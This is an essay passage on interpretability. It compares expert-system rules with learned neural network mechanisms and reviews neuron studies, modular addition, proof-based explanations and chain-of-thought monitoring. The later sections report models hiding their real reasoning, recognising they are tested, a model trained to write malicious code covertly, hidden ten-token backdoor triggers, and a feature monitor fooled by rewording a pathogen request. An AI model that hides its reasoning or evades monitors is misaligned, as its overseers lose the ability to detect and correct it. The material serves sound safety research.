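Understanding such programs is hard because their rules don't refer to each other. Each rule applies when its conditions hold and then changes a shared record, which can make other rules apply. Suppose one rule puts a disk controller in the first free slot of a cabinet and another puts a memory board there. If both apply, the engine has to select one, and engines of this kind commonly ran the rule with more conditions.

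Suppose a maintainer adds a condition to the memory rule so that it no longer applies to one old type of cabinet. The memory rule may now have more conditions than the disk rule. If so, the engine applies it first in every other cabinet, and the disk controller ends up in a different slot. Both rules are still easy to read, and neither refers to the other.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

Readable rules can also omit things that a reader needs to know. When a doctor asked MYCIN why it was requesting a piece of information, the program printed the rule it was trying to apply. Bill Clancey built a program that used the same rules to teach medical students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) explains why he found that the rules were not enough for teaching.

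The rules did not state the program's strategy. For example, one meningitis rule applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. The engine checks conditions in order, and age comes first, so the program doesn't ask whether a small child is an alcoholic. But the rule doesn't include this reason for the order. Swapping the two conditions would leave the rule's logical meaning unchanged but make the program ask absurd questions. The order of conditions and rules also determined the overall course of a diagnosis, such as settling on a broad class of infection before considering particular organisms.

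The rules also lacked medical reasons. One MYCIN rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth and discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can tell when to break the rule, for example if no other drug would save the child's life. The specialist had done that reasoning beforehand and put only the conclusion into MYCIN.

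In a new version called NEOMYCIN, Clancey and his colleagues wrote the strategy as separate rules that mention no particular disease. This made the program easier to explain, because people could read the strategy in a smaller set of general rules instead of inferring it from the order of the specific ones.

A person who spent a minute on each of MYCIN's roughly 500 rules could read them all in a long day. To understand the whole collection, they would also have to be able to predict, without running the program, what it would do with a new patient or after a change to the rules. Clancey's two examples show how someone could read every rule correctly and still fail to do this.

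Learned rules are harder to understand than hand-written ones. They consist of numbers, so someone has to work out what each rule means before anyone can read it. Researchers also can't ask an author what a learned rule is for, as Cyc's team could with its specialised reasoners.

### The heuristics hypothesis

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post, argues that a network may be easiest to understand as a large collection of learned rules. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function, such as a lookup or a bit of arithmetic. One example adds 5 to the score for "dog" if the network has detected a dog's ears and snout.

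The hypothesis is a strong version of the breadth view and has two parts. The first is that everything a network computes can usefully be described as heuristics. Any search or planning would also consist of heuristics, and a network would generalise by combining heuristics in ways absent from its training data. The second, which the post puts forward less confidently, is that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond.

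The post distinguishes three levels of success:

1. In a "weak victory", researchers can take any single forward pass (one run through the network, which produces one token) and break it into heuristics that reproduce the output without the rest of the activations. The post guesses that this would take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 heuristics.
2. In a "medium victory", they know all the heuristics that a model uses for a particular task, however the details of the task vary.
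3. In a "strong victory", they know every heuristic in the model and how they all combine.

An expert system provides a weak victory automatically, because its engine can print the rules it used on a case. MYCIN's builders could see those rules from the start, and XCON's maintainers could examine the rules behind any faulty order. Both teams' difficulties came at the other two levels. According to the post, a weak victory needn't show what a model would do with a different input.

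The post also sets conditions for a good explanation. The heuristics have to match what the model computes, cover all of it, include nothing unnecessary and make sense to people, probably with help from AI. Several explanations of the same forward pass could meet these conditions, and according to the post, there is no need to find a single true one.

The post acknowledges its main weakness, which is that a large enough bag of heuristics can describe anything. The claim that people will be able to understand the heuristics would be easier to disprove if it were false. But people could understand each heuristic and still not understand the whole, as happened with MYCIN.

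The post also warns that researchers can recover a simple heuristic more easily than a complex data structure, so they will find more simple heuristics even if a network contains plenty of both. This is called the streetlight effect. The neurons that respond to ranges and last digits in arithmetic were relatively easy to recognise from a plot. If a model also had an operation spread over thousands of neurons and several layers, the same plots would probably not reveal it.

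### The cost of reading a million rules

Suppose a person works 2,000 hours a year and takes one minute to read a rule and one minute to check whether two rules affect each other.

| Rules | Time to read every rule | Time to check every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 4 weeks | 400 years |
| 100,000 | 10 months | 42,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 8 years | 4.2 million years |

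A team of 100 people could read a million rules in a month. Some effects depend on how rules combine, and at that rate, checking all 500 billion pairs would take the team 42,000 years. Some effects depend on three or more rules. A million rules is the high estimate for one forward pass, and a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. Many rules would recur between passes, so reading them wouldn't take 500 times as long, but they could combine differently in each pass.

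Most pairs of rules may not interact. If each of the million rules affected only ten others, there would be 5 million pairs to check, and the same 100 people could finish in about five months. So how hard the work is in practice depends much less on the number of rules than on the number of interactions and whether researchers can find them without trying every pair.

Neurons in the same feed-forward layer don't affect each other directly, because the layer adds up their contributions, but they can interact through a later neuron. Suppose the later neuron activates only if its input is above 1, and two earlier neurons each contribute 0.6. Neither can activate it alone, but together they can. A researcher who ablates one will see the whole effect disappear and might credit that neuron with all of it. The description "contributes 0.6" is correct, but the effect of that contribution depends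 on the other neuron.

### Are single neurons readable?

A single neuron can store and apply a rule, so neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's rules. Many researchers had given up on interpreting them one at a time, because neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a neuron helps to represent many features and so responds to all of them.

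Researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to name than individual neurons, but the translation is approximate and loses part of the original computation. In 2026 several groups argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They estimated how much each neuron affects the model's preference for the right verb, kept those with the largest effects, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then calculated

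faithfulness = (score with the kept neurons − score with none) ÷ (score of the whole model − score with none)

The score is how strongly the model prefers the right form of the verb to the wrong one, and "none" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. Fixing all but about 200 neurons still gave a faithfulness close to 1. Fixing only those 200 made the preference almost vanish.

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so 200 is about 0.04% of them. Arora and colleagues explain that neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons because researchers had measured the output of a feed-forward layer, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits made from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from these outputs. When the researchers also used a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, the neuron circuits were about as small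 as circuits made from sparse autoencoder features.

Arora and colleagues also studied a two-step task in which the model is given a city and must name its state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for the city-to-state step, and changing those neurons changed the answer. These results come close to a medium victory for two narrow tasks. But the verb test used four fixed sentence templates, and everyday text requires a model to do many things at once.

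### "Already clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of about 26,000 words that makes a much broader claim. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He was one of the two researchers who found the circuit that made superposition well known, and he now thinks they misread it.

Many current models have neurons whose activations can be positive or negative. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and treats the two separately. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success all differed, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress.

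The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each job grew out of the one before, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might list two unrelated jobs. He calls this recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most of the neurons that still look mixed. The percentage also depends on whether weak responses count, such as those of a *Titanic* neuron to steam engines and other voyages. Cammarata warns against treating 90% as precise.

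His evidence from image recognition is stronger in one respect, because he could retrain the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he changed the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. Under superposition, a network short of neurons should pack unrelated concepts together, and he didn't see that.

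Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives theoretical reasons for a similar conclusion about language models. She expects this kind of compression in the vectors that pass between layers, where it is needed more, but not in the feed-forward neurons. If it happened everywhere, the overlapping features would interfere with each other too much.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

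Goodfire's technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which the feed-forward neurons are divided into blocks called experts and a router selects a few experts for each token. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts on every pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

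They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. To test the descriptions, they gave them to another model and asked it to do three things:

- It had to predict whether a neuron would activate in a given passage, which it did with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It had to estimate a neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. Substituting these estimates for a neuron that the researchers had switched off repaired 73% of the damage that any such substitute could have repaired.
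- It had to write text that would activate the neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last two tests are more impressive because a vague description wouldn't be enough to pass them. The 95% figure is easier to misread. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judging model is right 95% of the time, both for passages that strongly activate the neuron and for those that don't. The model will probably find the right passage but also flag about 50 others.

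In the second test, replacing a single neuron with an estimate left about a quarter of the repairable damage. A harder test would replace a whole layer this way. The errors might cancel out, or they might add up, as the effects of MYCIN's many weak rules could when the rules rested on the same evidence.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and how they affect a model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at the same time* in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can therefore respond to many different texts and still have a clear effect each time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron contributes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automatic description of what activates the neuron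 doesn't mention the name.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. This makes distributed storage less of an obstacle to understanding the model. If a fact about the *Titanic* depended on neurons for ships, ice and 1912, someone could still follow how the model recalled it by reading several neurons instead of one.

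### How much does a readable neuron explain?

Cammarata's essay drew scepticism as well as enthusiasm. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three critical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it greatly changes the outlook for interpretability.

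Potts's first point is weaker now than it was in October, because Tigges and colleagues have since supplied measurements. Hilton's separate objection could be correct even if Cammarata's 90% figure is too. A neuron with one recognisable job is like a MYCIN rule that a doctor can read. But someone who knew the job of all 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would still have about 105 billion pairs of neurons to consider, and would not yet know anything about attention. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

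The measurements also depend on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model. The study repeated the test on 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, finding the smallest share of neurons that keeps the rise in loss to 2.9% for each. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token. The last column of the table applies the earlier assumption of one minute per neuron.

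| Model family | Parameters, smallest and largest | Neurons needed per token | Working months to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000, 286,000 | 1, 29 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000, 187,000 | 3, 19 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000, 105,000 | 5, 11 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000, 170,000 | 12, 17 |

These counts fall within the heuristics post's range of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Percentages can be misleading because a larger model needs a smaller share of its neurons at any moment but a larger number of them, so someone explaining one of its predictions would have more to read. Frontier models are probably much larger than any of the 23.

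According to the study, Goodfire's test also left one block of neurons untouched, the expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included that block, Goodfire's method kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from how the router assigns tokens to experts. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire tested.

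A 2.9% rise in the loss may be small or large, depending on which abilities disappear. In the quantization model, with the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia models, a model that had learned 29% fewer items would have an avoidable loss only 2.9% higher, because the missing items are the rarest. The comparison is inexact, since the Pythia models are different and switching off weak activations isn't the same as unlearning items. Still, it shows that the average loss can change little even when many rare abilities are missing, which is a serious limitation of the measure if models are competent because of their breadth.

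### Unfamiliar texts and random networks

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how a model will behave in unexpected situations, and a description based on ordinary text may not apply there. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and on made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

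The made-up patterns are especially relevant to the two views because stored rules can't help much with a random sequence, whereas an induction head can continue it. If neuron descriptions predicted behaviour well on ordinary text but badly on made-up patterns, that would suggest they capture the learned knowledge but miss the general operations.

A meaningful description of a feature also doesn't prove that the network uses the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as features from trained transformers. An untrained network still passes on information about which word it is processing, so one of its features might be active for "doctor" and little else. The description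 "responds to the word 'doctor'" would be accurate, even though the network hasn't learned to do anything with the feature.

This finding is a strong reason to distrust labels based only on the texts that activate a part. It matters less for the neuron studies that also switched neurons off or changed them, because switching neurons off has no systematic effect on a skill the network doesn't have. Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions in the same model. Running their whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model would be a useful further check.

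### Reading by AI agents

AI agents have made it practical to read a very large collection of rules one at a time. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced a collection that covers 8.6 million neurons in nine models. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about 72 years of full-time work to read them all. At one minute per rule, 10,000 agents could describe a million rules in 100 minutes. Checking every pair of those rules at the same rate would take the agents 95 years, so they would still have to choose which interactions to examine.

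Circuit-tracing methods can help with this. The method Arora and colleagues use can estimate how strongly one neuron affects another on a particular input, without a separate experiment for each pair. Researchers could then have agents study only the strongest links. But the links that matter on one input may not matter on another, so this approach is better suited to a weak victory than to a strong one.

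*Neuron Persona Library* shows what agents can already do, and some of the problems. It took each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, pushed the model's activations in the direction the neuron writes to, and asked the model "Who are you?", then repeated this in the opposite direction. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus.

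Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, and no human has checked the labels. A neuron may also have a different effect on questions other than "Who are you?". Testing every pair of neurons, with both directions for each, would take 442,367 times as many trials.

People could check a random sample of such labels. If they examined 400 and found 20 mistakes, they could be fairly confident that the overall error rate was between about 3% and 8%. That is enough to judge the collection as a whole, but sampling is of little use for finding a rare and dangerous rule. If only one neuron out of 442,368 mattered, a random sample of 400 would have less than a 0.1% chance of including it.

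Using agents also leaves it unclear who has understood the model. If agents read a million descriptions and write a ten-page summary, a person who understands the summary understands the model only if the summary includes what Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules, such as why the parts operate in a certain order. The heuristics post suggests a practical compromise: an agent identifies all the heuristics that build a model's representation of, say, geography, and people treat them as one unit unless that unit becomes relevant to safety. This would work if the unit affected the rest of the network in only a few ways, which researchers would have to check.

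Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how networks work, by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect their activations directly.

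Neurons are already useful for some of this narrower work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also by Shone and Dunlap, reports that neurons chosen with the help of a Claude agent or a simple search usually detected harmful text better than keywords, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped auditors find behaviours that had been deliberately hidden in a model.

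The same study examined models that developers had edited to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods it tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and looking at the neurons helped explain how they hid it. XCON's maintainers needed the same kind of information to find out what an edit had actually changed.

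## Can a small number of general mechanisms be understood

If the machinery view is right, a model contains fewer things to find than the breadth view predicts, but they may be harder to recognise. Anyone can understand a specific rule, such as one about pregnant patients, but a general operation that emerged in training may not resemble any method people use. Researchers would then have to work out what it does before they could name it.

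### Adding by turning circles

The best-understood example is a small network that adds by rotation, the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for in GPT-J. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. For inputs *a* and *b*, it works as follows:

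1. It turns each number into angles. The number *a* becomes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* sets how far each step of 1 turns. The network uses five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the angles with trigonometric identities, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) and adds up the results for the five values of *k*. The answer with the highest total wins.

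When *k* is 14, each step of 1 is a turn of 44.6°. After several full turns, 100 ends up at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°. The identity gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940), or about −0.86, which is the cosine of 210.3°. This angle is the sum of the other two and also the position of 37.

A single value of *k* isn't enough. Eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full turn, so 45 scores 0.998 and is nearly indistinguishable from 37. The other values of *k* separate them. The table weights all five values equally, which slightly simplifies the real network.

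| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 53, which ties with 21.

For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the answers to its training pairs and failed on other pairs. The rotation method then developed alongside the memorised answers. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and the network became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. Training penalised large weights, which favoured rotation because it needs smaller weights than a table of answers does. The breadth view describes the early network well and the machinery view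 describes the later one well, even though the task and the architecture stayed the same.

Ablations support this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output increased the loss significantly, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas did not change accuracy.

This was possible because the task has an exact mathematical description, the network uses one main mechanism, and the researchers could run it on every input. The analysis still took a lot of manual work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the network as an example of how unfamiliar a learned method can be, since a person would probably add and carry.

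### Does the same mechanism turn up elsewhere?

Other researchers found networks that seemed to use a different algorithm, averaging the two positions on each circle instead of adding the angles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one method. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on one circle, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. A single neuron therefore looks much like the heuristics for ranges and last digits in Llama3-8B, and the general method is visible only in the neurons as a group.

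They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows very slowly. Suppose it picks frequencies at random and should have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of a tenth of the maximum score. For *n* numbers, it is enough to have more than

2 ln *n* ÷ (ln(π/0.1) − 1)

frequencies, which is 4 for 113 numbers and 12 for a million. A table of answers would grow from 12,769 entries to a trillion.

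*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a network that generates images of the answers. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that separately trained networks share small sets of directions that are necessary and sufficient for a task. One of the tasks it studied was matching verbs to subjects in GPT-2. An explanation of one network may therefore help explain another trained on the same task. It helps less with a different task because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out, the trigonometric method is specific to modular addition.

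### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

An explanation of how a network works can sound right and still leave out something important. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tests explanations by using them to prove that a network is accurate. Running the network on every input would prove this without any understanding of how it works. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of these checks, so a better explanation allows a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

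One study examined 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In each, an attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one lower, and copies what it attends to. If the numbers are 50, 45, 45 and 45, the 50 gets 99% of the attention, but if they are 50, 49, 49 and 49, it gets only 53%.

| What the proof relies on | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
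|---|---|---|
| Running all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the network divides into separate paths | 34 million | 95% |
| The full explanation of the mechanism | 2 million | 70% |

The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to assume the worst case wherever the explanation is incomplete. Suppose a network departs from the explanation in 100 places, each time by 1 unit in a random direction. The departures mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 10. If nobody can explain why they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to short proofs.

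If a network had memorised all 12,769 sums separately, getting one right would guarantee nothing about the next, so a proof that it adds correctly would have to check every sum. If it used a general method with 50 exceptions, a proof could cover the method once and then check the 50 exceptions. The length of the shortest known proof is therefore a rough measure of how much of a skill is general machinery, although a proof may be long only because nobody has understood the network yet.

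By this standard, Nanda and colleagues' account of the addition network had a gap. It described the feed-forward layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons do the trigonometry. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons do this in the averaging version of the network. Each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, which equals the cosine the network needs. The approximation is off by only 3–5%, but the best error bound they could prove from the explanation was 48–70%.

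Proofs can also help choose between explanations. Two teams had disagreed about how small networks combine rearrangements of five objects, the same 14,400 combinations as in the ball-and-cups example. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) couldn't get a useful guarantee of the networks' accuracy from either explanation. Their new explanation, which drew on both, allowed a check that ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

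### Few parts, but hard to understand

Even a tiny network can be hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) trains networks to do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that the largest of these networks that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have worked hard on one with 432 parameters but do not fully understand it.

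ARC requires an explanation to predict a network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as testing on random inputs would with the same amount of computing. For a network with ten parameters, a few calculations gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which matched the measured rate. Estimating that rate by testing would have taken tens of thousands of samples. In the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. They used the same idea to build a better network by hand, but most of the other 11 neurons in the original are densely connected and don't correspond to anything in the hand-built version.

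This is strong evidence against assuming that a small mechanism will be easy to understand. A person could read all 432 parameters in a day, at one minute each. But ARC's standard is much stricter than most practical purposes require. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) presents even matching random testing as an intermediate target towards complete understanding.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, these proofs could give meaningful guarantees for individual feed-forward layers but not for the whole model.

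### Can researchers separate the operations from the knowledge?

A short proof about a language model could cover at most its general operations. An induction head copies any token, so one argument might cover the whole vocabulary. But no general principle implies both that Paris is the capital of France and that spiders have eight legs. A proof that a model knows 10,000 unrelated facts therefore needs about 10,000 checks, however well someone understands the model's machinery.

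Some operations, such as binding, are separate from the facts they act on, but many of the attention heads that retrieve facts also store some of them. Researchers could explain what such a head does in general and still have a list of exceptions to explain.

### The workspace as a small target

The workspace that Anthropic found in Claude is attractive for monitoring because it holds only a few concepts at once, in a form that people can read as words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in safety tests, the lens used to read the workspace revealed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. In other tests it revealed "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that the model recognised it was being tested. Removing the representations of these concepts sometimes led the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise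 had not.

Another experiment suggests that the workspace influences behaviour. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the workspace. Removing these words from the workspace undid most of the improvement.

The workspace is a poor place to look for a harmful rule that works automatically. Claude's ability to continue a Spanish text hardly depended on the workspace, and a habit of adding a subtle flaw to a certain kind of program might depend on it just as little. Monitoring the workspace should work better for harmful behaviour that takes several steps of reasoning, because such reasoning depends on the workspace much more.

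### How faithful is written reasoning?

A chain of thought is even easier to read than the workspace, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did an addition included carrying a 1, but its network had computed the sum a different way.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI's 'Thinking' Text Is Hiding the Real Reasoning 75% of the Time*. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives a range of 1–20% for reasoning models, but also cites an evaluation of 12 open-weight models with faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. These differences make it hard to give a single figure for faithfulness. *Lie to Me*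 (2026) describes evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

Other tests change the model's written reasoning. If adding a mistake to one step doesn't affect the answer, the model probably didn't rely on that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which steps stopped affecting the answer 70–85% of the way through the reasoning.

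Models can sometimes answer correctly with no written reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out that they may have worked out the answer internally or memorised it. Slightly changing the meaning of the question helps to distinguish the two, because a model that has memorised the answer will tend to repeat it. *Position* (2026) suggests testing written reasoning in a similar way, by changing the factor the model described as decisive and checking whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies.

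Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10–14 points without reducing accuracy. This makes sense because such a reward doesn't depend on whether the text describes the model's real computation.

Written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Monitoring monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes a monitor needs to detect misbehaviour, which doesn't require a full account of the computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning works far better than watching only a model's actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

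Hint tests may overstate how much reasoning a model can leave out of its chain of thought on hard problems. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it can't follow 1,000 cup swaps that way, so some of the work has to appear in the text. As models learn to do more in a single pass, less of it has to. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on Astra, which found that the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

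### Three practical aims

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly by what it lets people do, such as predict the network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs. The breadth and machinery views have different consequences for three such aims.

| Aim | If models rely mostly on many simple rules | If models rely mostly on a few general mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one answer | Read the rules that contributed, perhaps thousands | Follow a few operations, once someone has worked out what they do |
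| Find a particular harmful rule | Search a huge collection for one readable item | Look for a harmful use of ordinary operations |
| Show that no harmful rule exists | Read every rule and check how they combine | Give a short proof, if nothing remains unexplained |

If a model uses a general mechanism, an explanation of one answer can be reused for others. Someone who understands the rotation method can explain all 12,769 sums. With many separate rules, the next answer may depend on a different thousand rules.

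Under the breadth view, a harmful rule may be easier to deal with if someone finds it, because it is a separate item that researchers can read and perhaps delete. But if a model deceives people by using its general abilities to plan and to predict what they will believe, there may be no deceptive part to delete, and damaging those abilities would also make the model worse at useful work.

Showing that no harmful rule exists is the hardest aim under either view. Suppose a model misbehaves only after an exact sequence of ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token sequences, so random testing will almost certainly miss the rule. Researchers could also mistake the rule for noise if it falls in the small remainder that an otherwise excellent explanation doesn't cover. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports early evidence that features interact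 strongly in models with hidden triggers. This may help researchers find such triggers, but it can't prove that there are none.

Some researchers now aim for guarantees that cover only inputs close to a given one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for attention patterns. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do it for sparse autoencoders and similar networks. Ladner and Althoff show why such guarantees are necessary with the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. After a small change in wording, the strongest features suggested workplace culture instead, so a monitor relying on them would have let the request through.

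Across five families of models, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 11 to 18 of the 20 strongest features in place, depending on the model and the method. The language model itself is part of the problem, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction after 21% of such replacements. Ladner and Althoff reduced the largest error they had to allow for by about 90%, but their method works only on one layer at a time, not yet on a whole model.

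### A readable process that draws on unread rules

The evidence so far suggests that language models combine general operations with written reasoning, both of which draw on a very large number of learned rules. The general process may be fairly easy to follow even if nobody has worked out what the rules are.

Suppose a model recommending a drug for a six-year-old writes that tetracycline is unsuitable for children under eight and chooses another drug. A doctor can check that statement without knowing which neurons produced it, and checking 20 written steps takes the same time whether the model has learned a thousand rules or a billion. Written steps therefore make individual answers much easier to assess. But if a bad rule stopped the model from ever considering the best drug, every written step could be correct and the doctor would see nothing wrong.

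A mixture also allows some guarantees that hold whatever the rules are. MYCIN's engine could only ask questions and print advice, so nobody had to read its 500 rules to know that it couldn't give a patient an injection. A language model's weights contain no such boundary, but the software around the model can provide one. If that software has no way to send email and no flaw the model could exploit, the model can't send email, whatever rules it has learned. The guarantee doesn't cover what a person does after reading the model's advice.
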